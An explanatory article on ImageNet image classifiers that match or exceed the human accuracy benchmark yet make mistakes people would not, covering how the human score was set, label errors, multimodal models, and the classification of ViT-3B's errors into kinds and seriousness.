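# Image classifiers that beat human accuracy but make mistakes people would not

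## Accuracy, errors and error profiles

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "container ship". Since 2012 almost all the leading classifiers have been neural networks, programs with millions of internal numbers that a training procedure adjusts using labelled examples. Researchers usually compare classifiers by accuracy, the share of test pictures they label correctly. On ImageNet, the field's best-known collection of test pictures, the top classifiers now score above the 94.9% that *Eval Factsheets* (2025) gives as the human ceiling. Accuracy reflects only how many mistakes a classifier makes, so a classifier and a person can have the same accuracy without sharing a single mistake. High-scoring classifiers make some mistakes that hardly any person would.

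John Launchbury, who then ran the Information Innovation Office at the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), described this pattern in a 2017 talk, the text of which Technica Curiosa published as *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. He called systems that learn statistically from data "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". His example was a photograph that a computer had captioned "A young boy is holding a baseball bat", which he said no human being would ever say. He also showed a picture of a panda that the machine mistook for a gibbon after a small engineered distortion.

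In May 2016, Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, warned at the Atlantic Council that when image-recognition systems fail, "they are wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong" (GCN, 2016). The fuller quotation in C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine* (2017) begins with the claim that the best of these systems are "statistically better than humans at identifying images". She showed a picture of a baby boy in denim overalls holding a toothbrush, an example she credited in her slides, *Powerful But Limited*, to Andrej Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. *Seeing More Clearly*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the boy in the same picture staring at the toothbrush and poking it with his free hand.

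*Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Li, 2014) describes a captioning system, which does more than classify. It uses two neural networks in series. The first turns the photograph into a list of numbers. The second writes a sentence word by word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary (8,791 words for the largest of their datasets), given the picture and the words so far. Either network could have caused the system to describe the baby as holding a baseball bat. Karpathy and Li had the impression that the system learned sentence templates and filled them in from textures. It captioned one photograph "woman in bikini is jumping over hurdle", and they guessed that the system had mistaken a volleyball net for a hurdle. At the search setting they favoured, about 60% of the generated sentences already existed in the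 training captions. So "is holding a baseball bat" may come partly from how people write about boys in photographs, as well as from the pixels, and nobody can tell from the caption alone which was responsible.

The paper's full-image captions relied on a network called VGGNet to process the photograph. Karpathy and Li's lecture slides, *Automated Image Captioning with ConvNets and Recurrent Nets*, list VGGNet at 7.3% error on ImageNet, compared with roughly 5.1% for a human. Prabhakar's sentence therefore combined the accuracy of one group of systems with a mistake made by another. The toothbrush example illustrates the kind of mistake at issue well, but it is poor evidence about classifiers that outscore people, because VGGNet was not one of them.

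### From a photograph to a confidence

A photograph reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers. VGGNet takes 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all. Layer after layer of the network multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on, until the last layer produces one score for each class on the list: 1,000 scores for the version of ImageNet that most researchers use. A score can be any number, positive or negative. To make the scores comparable, the network converts them with a function called softmax, which gives class *i* out of *K* classes the value

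$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of class *i*. The resulting values lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Suppose that a classifier with only three classes gives a photograph the scores 3 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for chair. Softmax turns these into about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The classifier's answer is "dog", and its confidence in that answer is 0.71.

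Softmax compares the scores of the listed classes only with one another, so scores of −7, −8 and −10 produce the same three confidences as 3, 2 and 0. A photograph of a bagel would also get confidences that sum to 1 across dog, cat and chair, because the list has no entry for "none of these". Only testing on labelled pictures can show whether answers with a confidence of 0.71 are right 71% of the time.

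The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. Training runs a batch of labelled pictures through the network and computes a penalty for each, most commonly the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. If the photograph above shows a dog, the penalty is −ln 0.71, or about 0.34; if it shows a chair, the penalty is about 3.35. Backpropagation works backward through the layers to calculate how a slight change in each weight would change the penalty, and each weight is then adjusted slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Launchbury described repeating this 50,000 or 100,000 times.

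The penalty depends only on the network's confidence in the correct label. If the network gives "toothbrush" 0.2 for a photograph of a toothbrush, the penalty is the same whether the other 0.8 goes to "pencil" or to "baseball bat". Training with this penalty pushes a network toward fewer and less confident mistakes, but does not directly reward it for making sensible ones. Designers can add such a reward, but standard training doesn't include one.

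### What a test score covers

In a lay account by Defense Media Network, a network trained on pictures of dogs, cats and rabbits goes on to recognise countless pets it has never seen. Researchers measure how often a network recognises new pictures correctly by using a held-out test set of labelled pictures that play no part in training. Its score on the training pictures is a poor measure of this, because a large network can memorise many of them.

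An annual contest that began in 2010 set the pattern for testing classifiers on ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures for tuning and 100,000 test pictures for each contest from 2012 to 2014. The organisers released the test pictures without their labels, and entrants uploaded their predictions to a server that scored them. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a 2025 survey of how researchers evaluate vision systems, compares this to a closed-book exam. In everyday practice, researchers do not always test on pictures whose labels are withheld. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the VGGNet paper, used the validation set as the test set for most of its experiments. A team that keeps whichever version does best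 on a set of pictures will end up with a slightly inflated score on that set.

The organisers took the training pictures from ImageNet, whose makers had collected them by querying image search engines. They then collected extra pictures the same way and divided them at random between validation and test. A high test score is therefore good evidence of how a classifier will perform on new pictures from the same kind of source, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on pictures from a hospital scanner or a camera on a car. Researchers call a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it is used on a *distribution shift*. The shift can be a change of camera, or a motorcycle lying on its side after a crash when nearly every training photograph showed one upright.

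Even within the test set, "right" needs a definition. Labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much, so each ImageNet picture carries a single label. Russakovsky and colleagues give the case of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple: a classifier has no way to know which fruit to name. Their solution was to allow five guesses. If $C_i$ is the label of picture *i* and $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}$ are the five guesses, the error over *N* pictures is

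$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

where *d* is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. *Top-5 accuracy* is 1 minus this error, or the share of pictures whose label is among the classifier's five most confident guesses. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share whose label is the first guess.

Top-5 accuracy is fair to a classifier that names the apple, but it is also very forgiving. A classifier that ranks "baseball bat" first and "toothbrush" fifth is counted as correct on the baby's photograph, although any machine that acts on its first guess would act as if the photograph showed a bat.

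### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

A confusion matrix shows which classes a classifier mistakes for which others, information that an accuracy figure leaves out. It is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each label the classifier can give. Each cell holds the number of pictures of the row's class that received the column's label, so correct answers fall on the diagonal and mistakes fall off it.

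Imagine a test set of 100 photographs, 25 each of huskies, malamutes (a similar-looking sled dog), toothbrushes and baseball bats. Classifiers A and B both get 95 right. Each cell below gives A's count, then B's.

| True class | "husky" | "malamute" | "toothbrush" | "baseball bat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 20 / 25 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Malamute | 0 / 0 | 25 / 25 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Toothbrush | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 25 / 20 | 0 / 5 |
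| Baseball bat | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 25 / 25 |

Suppose two image classifiers, A and B, have the same accuracy but share no errors. A mistakes five huskies for malamutes, as many dog lovers do, while B mistakes five toothbrushes for baseball bats. A's confidence in its wrong answers is about 0.55, and B's is 0.98.

A system's *error profile* is the pattern of its mistakes, including which images it gets wrong, what wrong answers it gives, how serious the mistakes are, and how confident it is in them. The confusion matrix shows the wrong answers well but doesn't identify the individual images. If a second classifier also mistook five huskies for malamutes, but five different huskies from A's, its matrix would be identical to A's. Yet the two would share no mistakes, and someone with access to both could catch every mistake by checking the images on which they disagree. The matrix also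 becomes sparser as the number of classes grows. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it has 999,000 cells off the diagonal, but a classifier that is right on 95% of the 100,000 test images makes only 5,000 mistakes to record in them.

How serious an error is has to be judged from outside the data. Russakovsky and colleagues tried to build such a judgement into their contest, which at first also reported a hierarchical error, because they reasoned that confusing two breeds of dog does less harm than confusing a dog with a container ship. This measure keeps the formula for top-5 error but replaces the 0-or-1 value *d* with a distance in the tree of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes, which is the height of the lowest branch that contains both the guess and the true label. In practice, hierarchical, top-1 and top-5 error all ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the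 organisers used top-5 alone. That was reasonable for a contest, whose purpose is to rank. But average errors can produce the same ranking even when classifiers differ in what they get wrong, as A and B would despite tying on accuracy.

The harm an error does depends on how the classifier is used, and distance in a tree of meanings does not measure it. C4ISRNET's reporter imagined software mistaking a rake for an AK-47 in a drone feed. The tree puts a rake and a rifle closer together than a dog and a ship, because both are man-made implements, but mislabelling a dog as a ship in a photo album would harm nobody. For a kennel club's registry, A is the worse classifier, and B, which never confuses the dogs, is close to ideal.

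A classifier's confidence in its wrong answers determines whether anyone has a chance to correct them. If an operator sends every answer with confidence below 0.9 to a person for checking, that person will see all five of A's mistakes but none of B's five.

### Two senses of an unhuman mistake

The term *unhuman mistake*, like Prabhakar's phrase about being wrong "in ways that no human would ever be wrong", can mean two things. It can be a mistake on an image that most people classify correctly, whatever the wrong answer is, or a wrong answer that people do not give when they misclassify that image.

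A classifier can differ from people in which images it gets wrong or in which wrong answers it gives, and either can easily happen without the other. If half of all viewers call a blurred photograph of a husky a malamute, a classifier that answers "container ship" has failed where people often fail too, but with an answer that none of them would give. A classifier that answers "malamute" for a sharp photograph of a husky has failed where most people succeed, though its answer is the one the few mistaken viewers would give. Launchbury's complaint about the toothbrush photograph was that nobody would say "baseball bat", but almost anyone would also get that photograph right. It is therefore an example of both differences, which probably explains why it worked so well on a slide.

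A mistake that people would not make can mean either an error on an image that people classify correctly or a wrong answer that people would not give. To identify the first kind, researchers need to know how many people classify each image correctly. They also have to decide which people to test, because dog breeders and passers-by would differ on which huskies are hard to classify. To identify the second kind, researchers need people's wrong answers, and easy images produce few. If all fifty viewers label an image "toothbrush", there is no human error to compare with the classifier's.

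## How the human score on ImageNet was set and passed

*Eval Factsheets* gives a human ceiling of 94.9% for ImageNet. That figure comes from one person, who labelled 1,500 test pictures in 2014, with five guesses for each picture, and got 5.1% of the pictures wrong. Early the next year, a group at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% for a classifier, and many people have since treated ImageNet as a task on which machines beat humans. Whether they do depends a good deal on which humans take the test and whose labels count as correct.

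### The class list and the labels

Russakovsky and colleagues drew the 1,000 classes from WordNet, the tree of word meanings that ImageNet uses. In 2010 they picked classes at random and removed the obscure ones. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list has not changed since. It includes about 120 dog breeds but no general "dog" class, because the organisers meant no class to contain another.

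To find pictures of a whippet, ImageNet's builders queried search engines for "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a set of pictures with a definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia, and ticked the pictures that contained an example of the class. A picture entered the collection if enough workers agreed. Harder classes needed more votes, perhaps five for a Burmese cat and fewer for a cat.

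The workers who labeled ImageNet only had to accept or reject a label taken from the search query used to find each picture. Anyone taking the test has the much harder job of picking the right label out of 1,000.

### One annotator and 1,500 pictures

To test people, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed one picture beside the full list of classes. Similar classes were listed together, each with 13 example pictures from the training set, and the person could scroll or search before choosing five classes. Untrained people found this extremely hard, most often because they did not know the right class existed, so the team relied on two annotators who practised first.

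The first annotator practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500, at about one a minute, though a picture of a terrier or a monkey could take several minutes. The annotator got 76 wrong (5.1%). GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest, got 102 of the same pictures wrong (6.8%). If the two were equally accurate, a human lead of that size (about 1.7 points) would occur by chance only around 2% of the time.

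The second annotator practised on 100 pictures, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same pictures. Nearly half of these mistakes came from overlooking the right class in the list. If this had been the only annotator, GoogLeNet would have counted as superhuman in 2014. The two annotators tended to get different pictures wrong. Of the 204 that both labelled, 25 were mislabelled by one annotator and only 5 by both. Counting a picture as correct if either annotator was right gives an error of 2.4%, against GoogLeNet's 4.9%.

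The first annotator's mistakes came mostly from gaps in knowledge. In 28 of the 76 mistakes, the person confused similar breeds or species. In another 18, the person did not know that the class was on the list, and in 4, the person had seen too few examples of it. For instance, all 13 sample Kelpies had black coats, but the dog in the picture was brown. GoogLeNet made only 7 mistakes over fine distinctions between species, but it missed 22 pictures in which the object was small or thin, such as an ant on a stem or the sunglasses on a standing person. It also missed 13 pictures with a photo filter and about 6 that showed the object as a sketch, toy, statue or shadow. None of the annotator's mistakes were due to tiny objects, abstract depictions or filters.

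GoogLeNet and the annotator both made errors on images that contained many of the listed objects (24 and 12 errors, respectively). GoogLeNet's other errors look like ones people would not make, although one annotator's results cannot establish what most people would have got right.

### What passing 5.1% meant

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reached an error of 4.94% by combining the outputs of six networks. Their best single network had an error of 5.71%, worse than the annotator's 5.1%. They measured the 4.94% precisely, on all 100,000 test pictures, but the human figure came from a sample of 1,500, so the annotator's long-run error could plausibly lie anywhere from about 4% to 6%. On 1,500 pictures, an error of 4.94% would be 74 mistakes, against the annotator's 76. Russakovsky and colleagues had found five wrong labels in the sample, which is more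 than this difference of two pictures.

Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general", and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday categories in cases trivial for people. Their networks made no mistakes in 113 classes, but missed 49% of letter openers and 38% of spotlights. For one photograph labelled "spotlight", the five guesses were acoustic guitar, stage, microphone, electric guitar and banjo. The networks did well at naming a coucal (a kind of cuckoo) or a komondor, which most people would recognise only as a bird and a dog.

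The human benchmark of 2015 was the score of one trained annotator on one sample of images, with a class list in which about an eighth of the classes were dog breeds. If the list had instead included 120 kinds of kitchen utensil, the person might well have scored higher than the classifiers.

### Five trained labellers

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues spent a year on a better comparison of human and machine accuracy, published as *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They began with how answers were scored. They considered top-5 accuracy too lenient, because five guesses can cover all five turtle classes on the list. They considered top-1 accuracy too strict, because it marks "gown" wrong for a photo of a wedding party if the image is labeled with the picket fence in the background.

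Their remedy was *multi-label accuracy*, the share of images for which a network's first guess matches any label that reviewers accept as correct. Three of the authors marked as right or wrong each of the 182,597 different predictions that 72 networks had made on 40,683 images. They found that 18.2% of the images from the ImageNet validation set had more than one correct label. For a typical network, multi-label accuracy was 8.9 percentage points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5 accuracy.

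Five authors then trained as labellers. They practised on terriers, monkeys and stingrays with immediate feedback, consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience, and wrote a 400-page guide to the classes. In the test, each labelled the same 2,000 pictures, half from the ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set with the same classes. They could consult the guide and 100 example pictures per class. The median time was 26 seconds a picture, but some pictures took as long as 40 minutes. The table gives multi-label accuracy in per cent, first for all classes and then for the 590 classes of inanimate objects.

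| | ImageNet, all | ImageNetV2, all | ImageNet, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (an older network) | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixResNeXt (the best network) | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
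| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

Across all classes on the original pictures, FixResNeXt beat two labellers and lost to three, but only labeller E had a clear lead over it (1.8 points, p = 0.037). This suggests that in 2020 the best network was about as accurate as a well-trained person. That was five years after the headlines, and the five labellers beat the networks of early 2015 by 3 to 9 points.

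All five labellers were more accurate than every network on pictures of objects. All five labellers mislabelled the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks mislabelled the same 27 pictures, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Only two pictures, both with dogs in them, were mislabelled by every labeller and every network.

The set-up may have favoured the human labellers. Labellers A, B and C had already reviewed the test pictures and their labels. Memory probably explains little, though, because they stayed away from the data for six months before training, and D and E, who had never seen the pictures, did at least as well as most of the others. A more serious problem is that the five labellers also decided afterwards which answers to accept. They could not look up their own answers during this review, and they mixed in network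 predictions, but people who have trained and written a guide together tend to agree on borderline cases. This agreement could easily have raised their scores by a point across all classes, but it seems unlikely to have raised them by ten points on photographs of cups and nails.

### New pictures from the same recipe

ImageNetV2 came from an earlier paper by Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Researchers had been tuning networks against the same ImageNet pictures for years, and the four wanted to know how the networks would do on new ones. They followed the original collection process as closely as they could, gathering photographs from Flickr for the same 1,000 classes and asking Mechanical Turk workers whether each photograph contained its class. For the main version, they chose photographs that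 workers had confirmed about as often as the old ones. Even the best networks' top-1 accuracy was about 11 points lower on the new set.

The replication kept the same classes and did not distort the images, so the distribution shift was very mild. One explanation for the drop is that the new pictures were harder. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) cites later work that traced the drop to a statistical bias in how the replication chose its pictures. A handful of workers gives only a noisy estimate of how recognisable a picture is, and choosing by that estimate can let in pictures that are less recognisable than intended.

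The human results limit how much that explanation can account for. With multi-label marking, which avoids most labelling problems, the three networks in the table still lost between 5.3 and 8.4 points on ImageNetV2. FixResNeXt lost 5.9 points even though it had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. No labeller's score moved by more than one point, and labeller C did slightly better on the new pictures. With a thousand pictures per set, each of these changes has a margin of error of about two points, which is too small to account for the difference between networks and people. The new pictures were harder for the networks but not noticeably harder for people, so all five labellers beat the best network on ImageNetV2.

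### Wrong and missing labels

Label errors do not lower human and network scores equally. Beyer and colleagues traced many of them to the yes-or-no question that the original workers answered. A worker who sees a feather boa and the question "is there a quill here?" may well say yes because "feather boa" was not offered as an alternative. Workers labeled a school bus a "passenger car" in the same way. Other errors come from the list of classes, which separates "sunglass" from "sunglasses" and "laptop" from "notebook".

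To correct the validation labels, researchers used several networks to propose candidate labels for each picture. They kept the old label where all the networks agreed with it, and otherwise asked five raters whether each candidate was present. This left 3,163 of the 50,000 pictures with no acceptable label.

The new labels let researchers check whether networks had learned to guess the old ones. Almost every photograph labelled "desktop computer" also shows a monitor, a keyboard or a desk. A classifier that recognised everything in the photograph and picked one correct label at random would match the old label about 30% of the time. Two leading networks matched it 71% of the time. They had apparently learned from the training pictures what sort of photograph a search for "desktop computer" brings up. This knowledge of how the dataset was assembled raises their top-1 scores, but a person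 who has practised on 500 pictures has little chance to acquire it.

By 2020 the best networks agreed with the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. Past that point, a higher score on the original labels is weak evidence of better recognition. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller raised a similar concern in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They estimated that at least 6% of the validation labels were wrong. On the pictures they corrected, smaller networks tended to beat larger ones that had ranked above them on the original labels.

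Labels for wild animals are particularly unreliable. For *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2023), 20 specialists checked all 13,450 validation pictures of wild species and judged 12.3% of the labels wrong. The figure for reptiles was 27%, and hardly any of the 50 pictures labelled "black-footed ferret" showed one. Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated an error rate of 0.3% for the whole collection after checking 1,500 pictures themselves, but it takes a specialist to notice that an animal has been labelled as the wrong species.

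Wrong species labels affect the human comparison because species were the one area where GoogLeNet clearly beat the annotator in 2014. A network that matches a wrong label for a snake has learned how non-experts label snakes, and a herpetologist who identified the same snake correctly would be marked wrong. The networks' advantage on dogs is more reliable. Shankar and colleagues consider the dog labels high quality because they come from Flickr captions, which the dogs' owners often wrote.

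### The 2026 re-annotations

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), at the Czech Technical University in Prague, have gone furthest in correcting the labels. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, seven annotators they had trained re-labelled all 50,000 validation pictures, drawing a box around every listed object that a viewer would notice at once. They found about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that contain nothing on the list. A third of all pictures have more than one correct label, compared with 18.2% in the sample that Shankar and colleagues reviewed. The difference comes partly from the newer study's more exhaustive search.

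Correcting the labels helps some kinds of model much more than others. A *supervised* classifier trains on ImageNet's own labelled pictures. A *multimodal* model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, is a language model that also accepts pictures, and its makers did not train it specifically for ImageNet's classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on new labels for 625 of the classes, leaving out most of the species that only an expert can identify. The five multimodal models gained between 6.0 and 10.8 points, while EVA-02, the leading supervised network, went from 90.1% to 90.0%. Its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7.

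EVA-02 still ranked first of 13, and the five multimodal models still took the last five places. The changes came in the middle, where SigLIP 2, which learned by matching pictures to captions, overtook the supervised EfficientNetV2. Volkov and colleagues found a similar pattern on the full set of classes with newer models. GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02 stayed at about 91%.

The order reverses on pictures whose original label was wrong. Among those with a single correct label, GPT-5.4 got 46% right and EVA-02 got 36%. The scores in Kisel and colleagues also give a rough estimate of how often each model repeated the wrong label. EVA-02's answer matched the old label but was wrong under the new ones on about 5.8% of all pictures. Pictures with a wrong old label and some correct replacement make up about 9.5% of the set, so EVA-02 repeated the mistake on roughly six in ten of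 them. GPT-4o did so on closer to four in ten. Part of the supervised networks' lead on the original labels therefore came from reproducing ImageNet's errors.

These corrections have their own bias, because the annotators could see model predictions as they worked. When Kisel and colleagues had annotators revisit the disputed pictures with GPT-4o's answers among the options, GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose from about 34% to 55%. Some of that rise surely came from GPT-4o being right where the first annotators were wrong, but some may have come from people deferring to a plausible suggestion. Volkov and colleagues are now using multimodal predictions in their final check of the whole set, and they acknowledge that such predictions can influence annotators.

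The multimodal models' low overall rank may also be a poorer measure of how well they recognize images than it seems. Even with all 1,000 class names in the prompt, GPT-4o gave an answer that was not on the list for about 5% of pictures, and one of the open models did so for 27%. Kisel and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by mapping each of these answers to the nearest class name. Not knowing the list also greatly raised the second human annotator's error rate in 2014.

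### Which human is the benchmark

Neither of the Prague papers measured human accuracy on the test, so they give no human score to compare with EVA-02's 91%. That 91% shouldn't be compared with labeller E's 97.3%, because the two scores use different sets of accepted labels.

The human score on ImageNet depends on how much training the person has had. Someone with no training would lose to any good classifier on the full list of categories, since few people can name 120 breeds of dog. An annotator who had practised on a few hundred pictures was about level with the best networks of early 2015, and annotators with months of preparation were level with or slightly ahead of those of 2020. These annotators all worked slowly, with example pictures beside them. Training changes the human score by several points, which is more than the margin by which anyone has claimed to surpass it.

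The choice of person matters much less for everyday objects. All five labellers beat the best network of 2020 on these, by 2 to 4 points on the old pictures and by 8 to 11 on the new ones. This is the strongest evidence that people were still better at part of the task after networks had passed the headline human score, but it comes from five people, all of whom helped write the paper, and from networks that are now six years old. Newer models may have closed the gap. To find out, researchers would need to have those models and a new group of people label the same new pictures, with neither having helped decide which answers are right.

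## Sorting a classifier's mistakes by kind and seriousness

By 2022 the best networks made so few mistakes on ImageNet that a small group of people could look at every one. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, did this for ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion weights and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches to combine. They used the roughly 20,000 validation pictures for which Shankar and colleagues had already reviewed multiple labels. ViT-3B's multi-label accuracy on these pictures was 96.3%, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

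### Clearing the false alarms

The researchers served as the expert reviewers themselves, in a panel of five. They began with 221 answers that nobody had reviewed because no earlier network had given them. Each panelist judged all 221 while viewing the picture, the network's answer, its confidence and the accepted labels. When the five disagreed, they discussed the picture and then voted. In one photograph, ViT-3B had answered "taxi cab" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, searched for taxis in that city and found the same car model and style of licence plate.

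This round cleared 140 answers. The panel then reviewed the other 536 again, including many that Shankar and colleagues had rejected. In total it cleared 298 of the 676, because the answer was right or debatable or the original label was wrong. The paper's title refers to a ring of unbaked dough, labelled "dough", that ViT-3B classified as a bagel. With 378 mistakes left, the network's multi-label accuracy rose to 97.9%.

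The new labels also update the comparison with people. On the 1,000 original pictures that Shankar's five labellers classified, ViT-3B scored 97.8% and the best labeller 97.4%. Greedy Soups, a stronger network made by averaging the weights of several trained versions, scored 98.6%. The labeller still led on objects, with 99.0% against 98.8% for Greedy Soups. So by 2022 the gap on everyday objects had almost closed, at least on the original pictures. The comparison somewhat favours the networks, because the panel re-examined all their mistakes but did not do the same for the labeller's.

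The figure of 378 is probably too low, because the panel examined only answers that the existing labels counted as wrong. Volkov and colleagues show a validation picture labelled "pier" that contains a suspension bridge and a cliff. A network that answers "pier" is marked correct, so the panel doesn't review the picture.

### Four kinds of mistake

The panel sorted the remaining mistakes into four kinds. In a *fine-grained* mistake, the network confuses two similar classes, as when ViT-3B classified a wall clock as a sundial. In an *out-of-vocabulary* mistake, the picture shows something that has no class of its own, and the network picks the closest class available. For example, one picture labelled "syringe" also shows a chinchilla, which ViT-3B classified as a hamster. ImageNet has no chinchilla class, so a person limited to its classes might well have done the same.

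In a *spurious correlation* mistake, the model seems to have based its answer on the surroundings. For example, ViT-3B answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no computer in view. A *non-prototypical* mistake involves an object that looks unusual for its class, such as a stove that the network mistook for a hamper.

The table gives the percentage of each kind for ViT-3B, for a sample of its mistakes on ImageNetV2 and for Greedy Soups.

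| | ViT-3B, ImageNet (378 mistakes) | ViT-3B, ImageNetV2 (53) | Greedy Soups, ImageNet (249) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 64.0 | 66.0 | 69.1 |
| Out-of-vocabulary | 14.3 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8 | 15.1 | 12.9 |
| Non-prototypical | 7.9 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Rated major | 40.7 | 41.5 | 35.7 |

The columns differ by no more than chance would produce, but the two models differed more in which pictures they got wrong. Before the panel reviewed Greedy Soups' new answers, the model had 341 apparent mistakes, half of them on pictures that ViT-3B had got right.

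The panel also looked for pairs of classes that ViT-3B repeatedly confused, since more training pictures of those classes might fix many mistakes at once. Most pairs appeared only once or twice. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) reports much more repetition for multimodal models on tests of closely related classes, where the 100 most common confusions from one set of labelled pictures accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes on another. Part of the difference may be due to sample size, because the panel had only 378 mistakes spread over 1,000 classes, so few pairs were likely to repeat.

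### Major and minor mistakes

The panel also rated each mistake for seriousness. A *major mistake* is an answer that a person who knows the class definitions would find obviously wrong. For example, ViT-3B labeled some pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle", which was a major mistake even though the pieces have a jigsaw-like outline. A *minor mistake* is one that such a person would probably call wrong but might have to think about, such as "Great Pyrenees" for a kuvasz, another large white dog. About 155 of ViT-3B's mistakes, or 40.7%, were major.

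These ratings depend on the model's answer as well as the picture. If ViT-3B had called the kuvasz a toaster, the mistake would have been major. A major mistake is therefore close to the second sense of an unhuman mistake, a wrong answer that people do not give.

Vasudevan and colleagues largely concede that "obviously wrong" means obvious to five machine-learning researchers. They write that their judgements reflect the panel's worldview, and that none of them is a world expert on dogs or other animals. They argue, however, that they took more care than the original labellers did. They used each class's validation pictures to decide what the class covers, even where these clashed with their own idea of it, and they released every rating so that others can disagree.

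That is a fair defence of the ratings as careful opinion, but it does not establish the paper's stronger claim that most people would probably not make these mistakes, because the panel did not test this on anyone else. The panelists also saw the network's answer before they judged it, which is very different from naming the object unprompted. The dough is a safe enough example, but a stricter or more lenient panel could easily move the 40.7% by ten points, since many mistakes are borderline between major and minor.

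### The 68 pictures of ImageNet-M

Vasudevan and colleagues wanted a test on which a good classifier should eventually score 100%. They took the roughly 155 pictures on which ViT-3B had made a major mistake and ran three more networks on them: Greedy Soups, a network pre-trained on Instagram photographs, and a version of CoCa trained on pictures with text but not on ImageNet's labels. They kept the 68 pictures on which at least three of the four networks made a major mistake and called the set ImageNet-M.

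More than half of the pictures in the set (36) are fine-grained confusions, so a mistake between similar classes can still be obvious. Another 15 are spurious correlations, 12 are out-of-vocabulary and 5 are non-prototypical.

ViT-3B scores zero because of how the images were selected. Of the 68 images, the Instagram network got 9 right, Greedy Soups 19 and CoCa 24, even though CoCa had the lowest multi-label accuracy of the four on the full set. Most older networks, going back to AlexNet from 2012, got between 10 and 25. Networks from AlexNet's time could score about as well as Greedy Soups only because the selection lowered the scores of Greedy Soups and the other three. Among networks that played no part in the selection, a version of CoCa with further training on ImageNet had the best score in 2022, with 42 right.

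Nobody appears to have published an ImageNet-M score for a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Kisel and colleagues, whose relabelled pictures include 16,177 with a single correct label that matches the original. EVA-02, the best classifier in their comparison, got 96.4% of these right. Among newer models, SigLIP 2 got 92.6% and Qwen3-VL got 77.8%. EVA-02 therefore misclassified nearly 600 pictures whose labels two rounds of annotators agree on, even though the set excluded most of the hard wild species. No one has sorted these mistakes, so it is unknown how many are major.

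One of their examples suggests why somebody should. EVA-02 called a suspension bridge a pier, while GPT-4o called it a steel arch bridge. GPT-4o is much less accurate across the full set, but its wrong answer here was more sensible.

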